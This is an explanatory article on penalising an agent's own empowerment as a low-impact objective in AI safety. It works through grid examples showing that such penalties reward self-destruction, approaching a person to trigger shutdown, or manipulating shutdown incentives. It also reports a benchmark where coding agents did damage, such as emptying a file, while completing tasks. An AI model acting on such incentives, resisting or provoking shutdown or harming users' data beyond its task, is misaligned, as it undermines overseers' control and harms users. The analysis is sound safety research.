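# Minimising an agent's own empowerment as a low-impact objective

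## What low impact and empowerment mean

An artificial agent has low impact if it does its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions could influence what happens afterwards. The idea of low impact comes from AI safety research, where researchers want systems that finish a job without damaging things nobody thought to protect. Empowerment comes from research on adaptive behaviour in organisms and robots, and its inventors meant agents to increase it. One proposal for low-impact agents instead has the agent keep its own empowerment small.

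### The side-effect problem

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. They expect that the robot will probably knock the vase over if it is rewarded only for moving the box. Its objective has no term for the vase, which amounts to indifference, so even a tiny saving of time is enough to favour breaking it.

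A penalty for breaking the vase would protect only the vase. The robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and a designer may not be able to list every such harm in advance, so researchers want one general penalty on side effects of any kind. Amodei and colleagues add that side effects are similar across very different jobs (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so a penalty that works for one job might carry over to the next. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of a room or a city often reflects what people want and a disturbance moves it away from that, though they note that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

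A problem close to the vase problem occurs in current coding agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave such agents ordinary programming jobs, then ran two hidden tests, one for whether the job was complete and one for a particular piece of damage. In one job, the user wants a script that adds the contents of a second file to the end of a first, and that can run many times without adding the same text twice. An agent met the last requirement by emptying the second file, though the first file came out exactly as the user wanted. On average, the leading agents completed 95% of the jobs correctly, but only 37% without the damage. These figures are not rates for everyday work, because Chen and colleagues built their 150 tasks from cases in which weaker agents had completed the job and done the damage.

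*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) starts from the intuition that an action has low impact if it makes little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. It connects this intuition to Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle of getting an AI to place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. "Nothing else" is hard to define because every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms. To write low impact into an objective, a designer therefore needs a measure of which changes count and a baseline state of the world to compare the present one with. Empowerment instead measures what the agent could bring about from its current state, regardless of what it has changed so far.

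### Agents, actions and bits

In the formal setting, the world is in some state at each time step. The agent receives an observation, which may show only part of that state, and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent as simply such a rule, a function from the history of actions and observations so far to probabilities for the next action.

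Reward is a number that the designer attaches to what happens, and training pushes the agent's policy towards collecting as much of it as possible. Turner and Multicore's *Impact Regularization* gives an example of how this goes wrong. A designer rewards a robot for crossing a room and counts later reward for less than earlier reward, so the robot's best policy is to sprint, making a huge mess on the way.

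Empowerment also needs some information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among eight equally likely possibilities has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $A$ be the position of a light switch and $S'$ the state of the lamp a moment later. Write $H(S' \mid A)$ for the uncertainty about the lamp that remains, on average, for someone who knows the switch position. Then

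$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

Suppose someone sets the switch by tossing a coin. If the lamp always matches the switch, the mutual information is 1 bit. If bad wiring leaves the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten, it drops to about 0.53 bits, and if the wire is cut, it is 0.

These values depend on how people use the switch as well as on the wiring. Someone who leaves it on all day sends no information through a perfectly good wire, because an input that never varies has no entropy to pass on. Channel capacity gets rid of this dependence by taking the best case. It is the largest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs can produce:

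$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

The maximum runs over every way of using the switch, so what remains is a property of the wiring alone.

### The definition of empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), applied this formula to an agent in a world. The agent's actuators (its motors, or whatever else it acts with) take the place of the switch, its sensor takes the place of the lamp, and the surrounding world is the wiring. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

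$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'),$$

where $A$ is now the agent's action and $S'$ is what follows from it. An agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same perceived result has an empowerment of zero. If it can reliably force the world into either of two states that it can tell apart, it has 1 bit.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot separate cause from effect in an agent's behaviour. For example, an agent that opens an umbrella whenever it rains produces a strong correlation between umbrella and rain. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, their introduction to the subject, deal with this by defining the channel through intervention. They set the action independently of everything else in the system, then see how the outcome changes. Opening umbrellas at random has no effect on the weather, so it adds nothing to the agent's empowerment over it.

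A single action often achieves little, so most work uses a longer look-ahead of $n$ steps. $A$ then stands for a sequence of $n$ actions, and $S'$ is the outcome after the last one. In the usual version, the agent fixes the sequence in advance and carries it out without observing the results along the way. The choice of $n$ matters because, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) note in *Keep Your Options Open*, empowerment reflects only the features of the environment that the agent's actions can reach within the look-ahead. A movable object six steps away contributes nothing to five-step empowerment.

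### Counting outcomes on a grid

In a deterministic world each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, and the formula reduces to counting. Anyone who knows the actions then knows the outcome, so $H(S' \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information is just $H(S')$. Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, and for $N$ equally likely outcomes it equals $\log_2 N$. Some distribution over actions always achieves this: pick one action sequence for each outcome and use each of them with probability $1/N$. As Salge and colleagues conclude, empowerment in a deterministic world is

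$$E = \log_2 N,$$

where $N$ is the number of distinguishable outcomes within the agent's reach. In a noisy world there is no such shortcut, and researchers usually compute the capacity with an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

The 2005 paper's first example is an endless grid of square cells. The agent has five actions, a step in each of four directions and staying put, and the outcome is the cell where it ends up. With a look-ahead of 1 it can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. With a look-ahead of 2 it has 25 possible sequences but can reach only 13 cells, because many sequences end in the same cell (left then right ends where staying put twice does). Its empowerment is then $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits. With a look-ahead of $n$ it can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells.

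In the mazes that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent that steps into a wall stays where it is. Under that rule, an agent in the corner of a walled grid can reach 3 cells in one step and 6 in two.

| Look-ahead | Action sequences | Cells in reach, open grid | Empowerment, open grid | Cells in reach, corner | Empowerment, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
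| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 21 | 4.39 bits |

The corner also shows why the definition takes a maximum. If an agent there chooses its five actions equally often, it stays in its cell three times out of five, because two of its moves run into walls. The mutual information between action and outcome is then 1.37 bits. To reach the maximum of 1.58 bits, the agent has to produce the three distinct outcomes equally often, for example by never choosing the moves into walls.

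### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, not on what it does. In the middle of the open grid, an agent that stands still for ever and one that wanders about both have an empowerment of 2.32 bits at a look-ahead of 1. The 2008 paper illustrates this by taking out the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, its body. The distribution $p(a)$ in the formula is also not a prediction of the agent's behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the choice of actions that attains the maximum as "a device for scoring the state". Abel and colleagues compare a car with a full tank of petrol to one with an empty tank. The full tank gives the car more empowerment, even while it is parked, because more outcomes are open to it.

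Realised influence does depend on behaviour. It is the information that an agent's actions, under its actual policy, carry about later outcomes, and it is zero for an agent that always stands still. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction between "potential" and "effective" empowerment, and complain that people sometimes confuse the two. In their example, a hiker at the top of a mountain with many trails leading down has high potential empowerment without taking a step. Effective empowerment comes from going down one trail or another. A robot in a room therefore doesn't reduce its empowerment just by staying idle. Its empowerment falls only if its situation changes, for instance if it moves into a corner.

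The word "outcome" has been ambiguous so far. Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment on the agent's own later sensor readings, which gives observation empowerment. Amodei and colleagues describe it in terms of the later state of the world, whether or not the agent can sense that state, which gives state empowerment. The two agree on the plain grid, because only the agent's position changes and the agent senses it.

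State empowerment and observation empowerment differ when the world contains something the agent can move but not see. In a second version of their grid, Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push, and used a look-ahead of 5. For an agent that sensed the box, observation empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close by, because there the agent's actions could change the box's final position as well as its own. For an agent that did not sense the box, it was 5.93 bits everywhere. Both agents could push the box equally well, so they had the same state empowerment, measured on the positions of agent and box together. In *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft, Csaky (2026) proves that state empowerment can exceed observation empowerment by at most the uncertainty about the state that remains after the observations. For an agent with poor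 sensors in a large world, nearly all of the uncertainty may remain, so this limit may allow a large gap.

### The original purpose of empowerment

Designers of adaptive systems usually write a new utility function for each system and each task. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment while looking for one that would fit any organism or robot without adjustment, and they were not trying to restrain agents. They noticed that many of the things organisms strive for increase the number of things they could do next, as sugar does for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Othello players follow a similar rule of thumb when they favour positions that leave them many legal moves. The 2005 paper sums up maximising empowerment as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people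 would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

Some early results fitted this hope. In a ten-by-ten maze, the cells with the highest 10-step empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to all the others, which makes them good places to wait for an unknown task. Ji and colleagues, who still aim to maximise empowerment, have since proved a version of this for worlds with a finite number of states. They showed that a state's empowerment sets a lower limit on how well an agent starting there can adapt to an unknown task, provided the possible tasks do not favour some outcomes over others. The guarantee can fail without that condition or in worlds with continuous states.

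Empowerment can account for death without any special rule. In a footnote on adding a predator to the maze, Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all actions of a dead agent as having the same effect, so that its empowerment drops to zero. Salge and colleagues go further and call vanishing empowerment "equivalent to the agent's death". They saw this as an advantage of the measure, since an agent that maximises its empowerment will try to stay alive even without a reward for doing so.

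## The proposal to make an agent minimise its own empowerment

### Where the idea came from

Amodei and colleagues reversed the original purpose of empowerment by proposing to penalise it. Their ideas for limiting side effects include a short passage called "Penalize Influence", about the positions an agent gets itself into. In their example, a cleaning robot brings a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. The robot may never intend to use the water there, and so far it has only moved the bucket. They would still prefer it to leave the bucket outside, because the robot could easily do a lot of damage with the water in that room.

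The bucket would add very little to a penalty on changes to the world, but it can add to the robot's empowerment, because a robot with water can bring about outcomes that a robot without water can't. Amodei and colleagues make a similar comparison with a key. An agent in a small locked room has low empowerment, but it has more if it also has the key, since within a few steps it could be outside and affecting things there. Agents that maximise empowerment tend to pick up keys and avoid walls. The proposal is to subtract empowerment from the reward as a regularisation term (an extra term that favours solutions with some property the designer wants), in the hope that the agent will leave the key alone unless the job needs it.

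An agent can have a large effect by mistake, as when the robot trips over its bucket, or on purpose, because the effect is a useful step towards its goal. Safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals, and typical examples are getting money or computing power. Participants in an online discussion in early 2017 raised the same idea of minimising empowerment with instrumental goals in mind. An agent that lacks the means to have a large effect can't have one by mistake or on purpose.

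The proposal relies on a link between control and damage. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the intuition that agents with more control tend to have larger side effects. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that the idea "as written would not quite work", because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment more than how much the agent changes it. For example, a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds little empowerment but allows a large impact. They left better variants to future research. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test worlds for safety problems, repeats the warning and suggests minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" component of empowerment.

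Having an agent preserve or increase its empowerment has problems too. According to *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), an agent that maximises empowerment would avoid irreversible side effects but would have an incentive to interfere with its surroundings. Penalising only reductions in empowerment would miss some side effects, because empowerment counts options without regard to what they are. A robot could destroy one option, gain another and keep the same score.

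### The objective in two forms

Amodei and colleagues describe the penalty only in words. To write it as a formula, let $E_n(s)$ be the agent's empowerment in state $s$ with a look-ahead of $n$ steps. The pure form has no task at all. The agent picks the policy $\pi$ that makes its total empowerment over a run of $T$ steps as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} E_n(s_t)\right].$$

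The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over all the ways a run under that policy could go. Nobody would build a useful machine this way, but the pure form shows what the penalty pulls towards when nothing opposes it. The practical form adds the task reward $R_t$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(R_t - \beta\, E_n(s_t)\bigr)\right].$$

The penalty weight $\beta$ is the amount of reward the agent gives up per bit of empowerment per step.

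For example, a robot might start in the corner of a walled room eleven cells square, with the same five grid actions as before and a look-ahead of 1. Its empowerment is 1.58 bits in a corner, 2 bits in other cells along a wall and 2.32 bits everywhere else. It can earn 10 units of reward by doing a job in the centre cell, ten steps away. Under the pure form, the robot stays in the corner permanently.

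Under the practical form, the robot weighs the 10 units against the penalty for the trip. The shortest routes there and back all take 20 steps, but their penalties differ. A zigzag across the open floor adds 13.4 bits to the total empowerment the robot would have accumulated by staying in the corner, while a route that follows the wall for as long as possible adds only 10.8. The robot therefore keeps to the wall, and it makes the trip only if $\beta$ is below about 0.93. This is roughly the behaviour the proposal is meant to produce, since the robot does the job from the least powerful positions that allow it.

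Adding up the penalty at every step has the side effect of penalising the agent for taking longer. Suppose a strong tool gives a robot 6 bits of empowerment and finishes a job in 10 steps, while a weak one gives 4 bits and needs 20. If the run ends with the job, the total penalty is $60\beta$ with the strong tool and $80\beta$ with the weak one, so the robot has an incentive to use the strong tool.

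A designer could instead penalise empowerment only at the last step. But then the robot could carry its bucket in among the electronics, use it and take it out again without penalty, and the original worry was about having the bucket in the room. Penalising each rise in empowerment from one step to the next, and rewarding each fall by the same measure, has much the same effect, because the rises and falls cancel and leave only the difference between the end and the start. Csaky relies on the same cancellation in a reward built from a different quantity.

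### What the formula leaves open

The formula doesn't specify whether the outcome is a state or an observation, and accounts of the proposal differ. Amodei and colleagues mean state empowerment, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes the penalty in terms of future observations. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, mentions switching between the two in a footnote, as one of many possible variations on the original definition. The choice matters a good deal for a penalty. The bucket counts under state empowerment because the robot could soak the electronics, but it counts under observation empowerment only if the robot could later sense some difference.

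An agent's calculated empowerment also depends on what whoever calculates it knows. Suppose a switch is equally likely to have either of two wirings, so that "up" turns the lamp on in one and off in the other. Someone who knows the wiring can choose whether the lamp is on, and so has 1 bit of empowerment over it. For someone who doesn't, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever they do, so their calculated empowerment is 0 bits. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that empowerment calculated without knowledge of the present state is never higher than the average calculated with it. If the penalty is calculated from the agent's own model of the world, an ignorant agent may therefore receive a smaller penalty than a well-informed one with the same body in the same environment.

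The look-ahead is another free choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* objects that empowerment is "discontinuously sensitive" to it, and that the choice is arbitrary. For example, a robot on an endless open grid might be five steps from a control panel where a single action selects any of 1,024 settings. With a look-ahead of 5, the robot can reach the panel but not use it, and its empowerment is 5.93 bits. Increasing the look-ahead to 6 raises its empowerment to 10.1 bits, because the robot can then use the panel.

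A very long look-ahead doesn't solve the problem. In the eleven-by-eleven room, a robot with a look-ahead of 20 can get from any cell to any other, so its empowerment is 6.92 bits wherever it stands, and it no longer has any reason to keep to the wall. In a room like this, only changes the robot can't reverse within the look-ahead, such as a door locking behind it, still affect its empowerment.

The usual version, in which the agent fixes its actions in advance, is called open-loop empowerment. In the closed-loop version, later actions can respond to what the agent has seen. Suppose a lamp goes on or off at random after the agent's first action, and the agent's second action can either toggle it or leave it. If the agent fixes its actions in advance, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off under any plan, so open-loop empowerment over the lamp is 0. An agent that sees the lamp before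 its second action can choose whether it ends up on or off, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

Salge and colleagues expected that including feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation. Leaving it out may be reasonable for someone who wants a rough guide to good positions. It is harder to justify in a safety penalty, because open-loop empowerment excludes the influence an agent gains by watching and reacting, and a capable agent would do a lot of that.

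$S'$ can be either the outcome after the last action in the look-ahead or the whole series of outcomes along the way. On the open grid with a look-ahead of 2, the first definition gives 3.70 bits, as before, while the second counts all 25 paths and gives 4.64 bits. Only the second counts effects that end before the look-ahead does, such as a brief power cut.

### Potential and realised influence

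It may seem odd to charge an agent for things it could do and never does. A designer could try to penalise realised influence instead, so that a careful robot with a bucket pays less than a careless one. Let $A$ be the agent's action in state $s$, chosen under its actual policy $\pi$, and $O$ the observation that follows. Realised influence is then

$$I_\pi(A;O \mid s) = H_\pi(A \mid s) - H_\pi(A \mid O, s).$$

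Neither entropy can be negative, so the difference can't be larger than $H_\pi(A \mid s)$. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so $H_\pi(A \mid s)$ is 0 and its realised influence is also 0, whatever the action does to the world.

A robot that tips its bucket over the electronics every time it enters the room is therefore not penalised. If it tips the bucket 99 times in 100 and otherwise stands still, it is penalised for at most 0.08 bits. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between two harmless parking places is penalised for a full bit. An agent can minimise this quantity just by being predictable, even if its actions are harmful.

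The penalty may not change what the agent does. In a fully observable world with finitely many states and actions, there is always a deterministic policy that earns as much reward as any other policy. That policy incurs no penalty on realised influence, so it remains optimal however large $\beta$ is, even if it breaks the vase.

Over several steps, the plain mutual information between actions and observations need not be zero for a deterministic agent, but this is no help. The agent that opens an umbrella whenever it sees rain is deterministic, and its actions carry information about the weather because the weather caused them. Directed information separates the two directions. For a run of $T$ steps, the part that goes from actions to observations is

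$$D(A \to O) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[H(O_t \mid O_{<t}) - H(O_t \mid O_{<t}, A_{\le t})\bigr],$$

where $A_{\le t}$ stands for all the actions up to step $t$ and $O_{<t}$ for all the observations before it. Each term measures how much the actions so far help to predict the next observation, for someone who has already seen the earlier ones. Csaky calls the sum "realized outward influence". A similar sum runs from observations to actions, and he notes that the two add up to the whole mutual information.

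In the umbrella example, all the information flows inwards, from the weather to the agent, which is correct. But the outward sum is zero for every deterministic policy. Given the starting state, the earlier observations determine the agent's actions, so knowing the actions doesn't improve the prediction of the next observation. An agent that floods the room whenever a red light comes on therefore has an outward sum of zero, even though its actions cause the flood.

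Causal information flow does better here. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, wanted a measure of what one part of a system does to another, since two parts can share information merely because they have a common past. Their definition replaces observation with intervention:

$$I(A \to O) = \sum_a p(a) \sum_o p(o \mid \hat a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(o \mid \hat a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(o \mid \hat a')}.$$

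The hat marks an action that someone sets from outside, regardless of what would normally have caused it. The formula compares the result of setting one action with the average result over all actions.

In one example, two variables copy the same random bit and a third copies one of those two. Suppose the bit is shown by a signal light, the agent's action and a wall display both copy it, and a lamp copies the action. The display reveals both the action and the lamp, so the mutual information between them given the display is 0. The information flow from action to lamp, with the display held fixed by intervention, is 1 bit, because setting the action differently would change the lamp. Information flow therefore captures the influence of a deterministic agent, which directed information did not.

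It does so only because this agent's action varies with the signal. The weights $p(a)$ in the formula are still the probabilities that the agent takes each action. If a robot always tips its bucket, whatever the signal, that action has probability 1, the numerator and denominator are equal, and the flow is 0. Intervention removes false correlations from the measurement, but actions the agent never takes still have zero weight.

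Empowerment, as Salge and colleagues define it, keeps Ay and Polani's interventions but replaces the actual probabilities $p(a)$ with whichever ones maximise the flow. A robot that always tips the bucket therefore has the same empowerment as one that never does, provided they have the same body and stand in the same place. This makes empowerment the serious candidate for a penalty, because it counts the robot's ability to tip the bucket among the electronics, and the robot can't avoid the penalty just by behaving predictably.

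But the agent can't lower the penalty by being careful, either, because its policy no longer appears in $E_n(s)$ and affects the penalty only through the states it leads to. To lower the penalty, the agent has to reach states in which it can do less, for example by leaving the bucket outside. Amodei and colleagues point out that it could also destroy a vase so as not to have the option of breaking it later. If the vase is the only thing within reach that the robot can affect, the robot has two possible outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment while the vase is whole, and one outcome and 0 bits after it breaks. With a hundred steps left in the run, breaking the vase at once increases the robot's total reward by about $100\beta$.

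## Why the lowest score belongs to a disabled agent

Destroying the vase removes one of the robot's options, but the penalty still counts any others it has, such as moving about or picking things up. A robot that destroys itself loses every option at once. Under many empowerment penalties, including some with a very small weight, self-destruction is the policy with the best score.

### Why zero is the minimum

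Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and the outcome, taken over all distributions over actions. It can't be negative, because learning the agent's actions can't, on average, make someone less certain about the outcome.

Empowerment is 0 exactly when every sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities for the possible outcomes, since knowing the actions then doesn't help predict the outcome. If any two sequences lead to even slightly different probabilities, empowerment is above 0. Suppose a lamp ends up on with probability 0.51 after one sequence and 0.49 after another. If the agent uses each sequence half the time, the mutual information between its actions and the lamp's final state is about 0.0003 bits, so its empowerment is at least that.

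An agent can move and still have zero empowerment. A robot whose steering responds at random to every command may drive all over a room, but it has no empowerment over its position, because its choice of command doesn't change how likely it is to end up in any given position.

A working agent almost never has zero empowerment. If it can either finish its job within the look-ahead or leave it undone, it has at least two outcomes to choose from, so its state empowerment is at least 1 bit. If it can only change the odds that the job gets done, its empowerment is lower but still above 0.

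An agent that only watches is an exception. Csaky proves that an agent with zero empowerment can still identify a hidden part of the world perfectly, as a fixed camera might read a display it can't affect. But a camera that can choose what to report has some influence if the report reaches anyone.

An agent can also have zero open-loop empowerment without being disabled. The agent with the randomly lit lamp did, although it could control the lamp by looking before it acted. Closed-loop empowerment, which Abel and colleagues define as the largest directed information from actions to observations that any agent could achieve, does count this control. They note that directed information can't be negative either. A dead agent's actions don't help to predict what follows, so its directed information is 0, which is still the lowest possible score.

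A disabled agent always has zero empowerment, because its actions make no difference to the outcome. An agent that maximises its empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid being disabled, while one that minimises it has a reason to become disabled.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes a simulation in which a safety mechanism switches a robot off whenever it comes within a fixed distance of a person. The robot's empowerment is zero inside that circle, so a robot that maximises its empowerment has a reason to stay out. If the designer reverses the sign of the objective, the robot scores best inside the circle and has a reason to approach the person and trigger the shutdown.

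Salge and Polani also describe a dungeon game in which the human player could kill a computer-controlled companion with an arrow. The companion maximised its empowerment and assumed that the player was equally likely to take any action, so it avoided the line of fire. A companion that minimised its empowerment would have a reason to stand there. It could do this without a "self-destruct" action, as long as it could reach a place where something was likely to destroy it.

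### What pure minimisation selects

Under the pure form of the objective, the agent's total empowerment over a run can't be lower than the empowerment of its starting state, which it can't change. An agent that disables itself on the first step reaches this minimum, because every later step adds 0. If it keeps working for longer, the total is higher.

In another paper from 2005, Klyubin and colleagues list two ways for an agent to increase its empowerment. It can move to a part of the world where its actions have more reliable effects, or it can modify its sensors and actuators. An agent can reverse either method to lower its empowerment, but moving usually leaves it with some. The lowest empowerment the robot in the eleven-by-eleven room could reach by moving was 1.58 bits per step, in a corner. If it ruins its motors, its empowerment falls to 0.

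When disabling itself takes several steps, the agent's empowerment along the way counts towards its total. Suppose the centre cell of that room is now an open shaft, and a fall wrecks the robot. The robot needs ten steps to reach the shaft from the corner, through cells with more empowerment than the corner has. If it follows the wall for as long as possible, its total is 20.9 bits, and the wrecked robot adds nothing after that. If it stays in the corner, its total is 20.6 bits after 13 steps and 22.2 after 14. For any run of 14 steps or more, the policy with the lowest total is therefore to walk to the shaft and fall in.

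Changing the measure of power may not help. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies an AI system that acts only by sending messages to a person, and sets out conditions that a measure of power should meet in that setting. One is that the system's power must be exactly zero when its messages have no causal effect. This requirement is sensible, and channel capacity meets it too. But if a measure meets it and can't be negative, a penalty on that measure is smallest when the system has no effect on anything.

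Most objectives, unlike this one, discourage shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down permanently. The right-hand room lets the agent choose between two places at every step, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment, while permanent shutdown leaves it with 0. The example's measure of power also ranks the right-hand room highest and shutdown lowest, and in a sense "most" reward functions favour either room over shutdown. The paper concludes that "it takes a very particular reward function to encourage the agent to shut down". Subtracting empowerment from the reward can produce such a function.

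### A robot that can destroy itself

In an invented example where the agent also has a task, a robot has four actions: move left, move right, work and destroy itself. These always lead to four distinguishable outcomes, so with a look-ahead of 1 the robot has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment while it still functions.

An episode lasts 10 steps. The job takes three steps and gives a one-time reward of 10 units. The reward depends on the world being in a state where the job is done, so it counts whether or not the robot survives.

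The penalty is $2\beta$ for each step that the robot begins in working order, including the step in which it destroys itself, and zero for each step after that. The robot begins all ten steps in working order if it does the job and then carries on harmlessly, four if it does the job and then destroys itself, and one if it destroys itself at once.

| Plan | Total score | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
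| Do the job, then carry on harmlessly | 10 − 20β | 8 | −10 | −30 |
| Do the job, then self-destruct | 10 − 8β | 9.2 | 2 | −6 |
| Self-destruct at once | −2β | −0.2 | −2 | −4 |

No other plan does better than the best of these, because any delay before the robot starts work or destroys itself adds $2\beta$ per step and earns nothing.

Doing the job before self-destructing is worth it only if the reward of 10 exceeds the penalty for three more steps in working order, which is $6\beta$. Above $\beta = 10/6$, or about 1.67, the robot never does the job. More generally, for a robot with $E$ bits of empowerment and a job that takes $k$ steps and pays $R$, the limit is

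$$\beta = \frac{R}{kE}.$$

If the job takes twice as long for the same reward, the limit is half as high. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) lists this kind of difficulty as the second challenge for low-impact AI. After defining low impact, the designer has to make sure that the system's impact isn't too low for it to do useful work.

Choosing a small $\beta$ avoids this problem, but the robot still destroys itself after finishing the job. By then it has no more reward to earn. Carrying on for seven more steps incurs a penalty of $14\beta$, while self-destruction incurs a penalty of $2\beta$, which is smaller for every positive $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.001$ the difference is only 0.012 units, but the robot gives up no reward by choosing the smaller penalty. The size of $\beta$ therefore determines only whether the robot finishes the job before destroying itself.

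The ability to self-destruct also adds to the penalty while the robot is still working. Without that action, it would have three possible outcomes and 1.58 bits of empowerment. Self-destruction adds a fourth outcome, a wrecked robot, so the robot is penalised for an extra 0.42 bits per step.

Without the self-destruct action, the robot has 1.58 bits of empowerment at every step whatever it does, so every plan incurs the same penalty of 15.85β. The robot then does the job at any $\beta$, since the penalty no longer affects which plan is best. This is partly because the example is so simple. In a world with buckets and keys, the penalty could still affect how the robot does its job.

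The same figures show when the robot would benefit from someone else switching it off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that if shutdown is worth 0, an agent gains by either preventing it or causing it, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero. At $\beta = 1$, the robot at the start of the episode can still score 2 by doing the job and then destroying itself. If a person switches it off permanently before the first step, it gets 0, so it has an incentive to avoid the switch. After the third step of work, the best it can do on its own is destroy itself and lose 2. If a person switches it off at that point, it avoids that loss, so it now has an incentive to get someone to press the switch.

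### Why irreversible disabling wins

A robot that switches itself off may not reach zero empowerment. If it can switch itself back on, it can still choose between two outcomes, staying off or turning on, so its empowerment with a look-ahead of 1 is 1 bit.

Suppose the robot's fourth action is to go to sleep instead of destroying itself. While asleep, it can either stay asleep or wake up. If it does the job and then goes to sleep, it gets a penalty of $2\beta$ for each of the four steps it begins awake and $\beta$ for each of the six it begins asleep. Its total is $10 - 14\beta$, which is better than carrying on but worse than the $10 - 8\beta$ for self-destruction.

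A robot that could either sleep or destroy itself would choose to destroy itself. With five actions, it would have 2.32 bits of empowerment while awake, so the penalty for four awake steps would be about $9.3\beta$ under both plans. Sleeping through the remaining six steps would add $6\beta$, while being destroyed would add nothing.

A longer look-ahead makes sleep less attractive. With a look-ahead of 2, the sleeping robot can wake up and then act. It has five possible outcomes: asleep, awake in the same place, further left, further right, or with a step of work done. Its empowerment is therefore 2.32 bits. A destroyed robot has zero empowerment at any look-ahead.

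The score depends on whether the robot can undo the shutdown itself. Suppose it can cut its own power but only its owner can turn it back on. While it is off, it can't affect anything, so its empowerment is 0. If the owner restarts it after the episode ends, it gets the same $10 - 8\beta$ as if it had destroyed itself. Even a small added penalty for damage would then make switching off score higher than self-destruction.

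This tie depends on when the restart happens. If the owner turns the robot back on at the start of step 8, the robot has to spend that step switching itself off again, which lowers its total by another $2\beta$, to $10 - 10\beta$. So if there is any chance of a restart during the episode, the robot does better on average by damaging itself so badly that nobody can repair it in time.

### When the result fails

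The robot may keep working if there is always more useful work to do. If each step of work gives a reward of 3 units, the robot gains $3 - 2\beta$ per step after the penalty, so it has no reason to destroy itself as long as $\beta$ is below 1.5. In general, the reward per step has to exceed the penalty per step for the robot to keep working.

Gaps between jobs make this harder. Suppose the episode is longer and another three-step job worth 10 units becomes available after five idle steps. The robot must stay in working order for eight steps to wait for the job and do it, which incurs a penalty of $16\beta$. It waits only if $\beta$ is below 0.625. If the gap is 20 steps, the limit falls to about 0.22. A robot that earns plenty while it works could therefore still destroy itself between jobs.

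The designer can also stop scoring the robot once the job is done. *AI Safety Gridworlds* does something like this in several of its test worlds, where an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches its goal. In the running example, a robot that does the job would then score $10 - 6\beta$ and have no steps left in which to reduce its penalty by destroying itself. Self-destruction at the start would still be worth $-2\beta$, so the robot would do that instead of the job if $\beta$ were above 2.5. Below that limit the robot survives, but only because nothing it does after the job is scored, so this approach doesn't suit a machine that has to remain in service under the same objective.

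Penalising self-destruction can also help. With a fixed penalty of 3 units, the robot destroys itself after the job only if the saving of $12\beta$ is greater than 3, so $\beta$ must be above 0.25. But the saving grows with the length of the episode while the penalty stays the same, so in an episode of 100 steps the penalty prevents self-destruction only if $\beta$ is below about 0.016.

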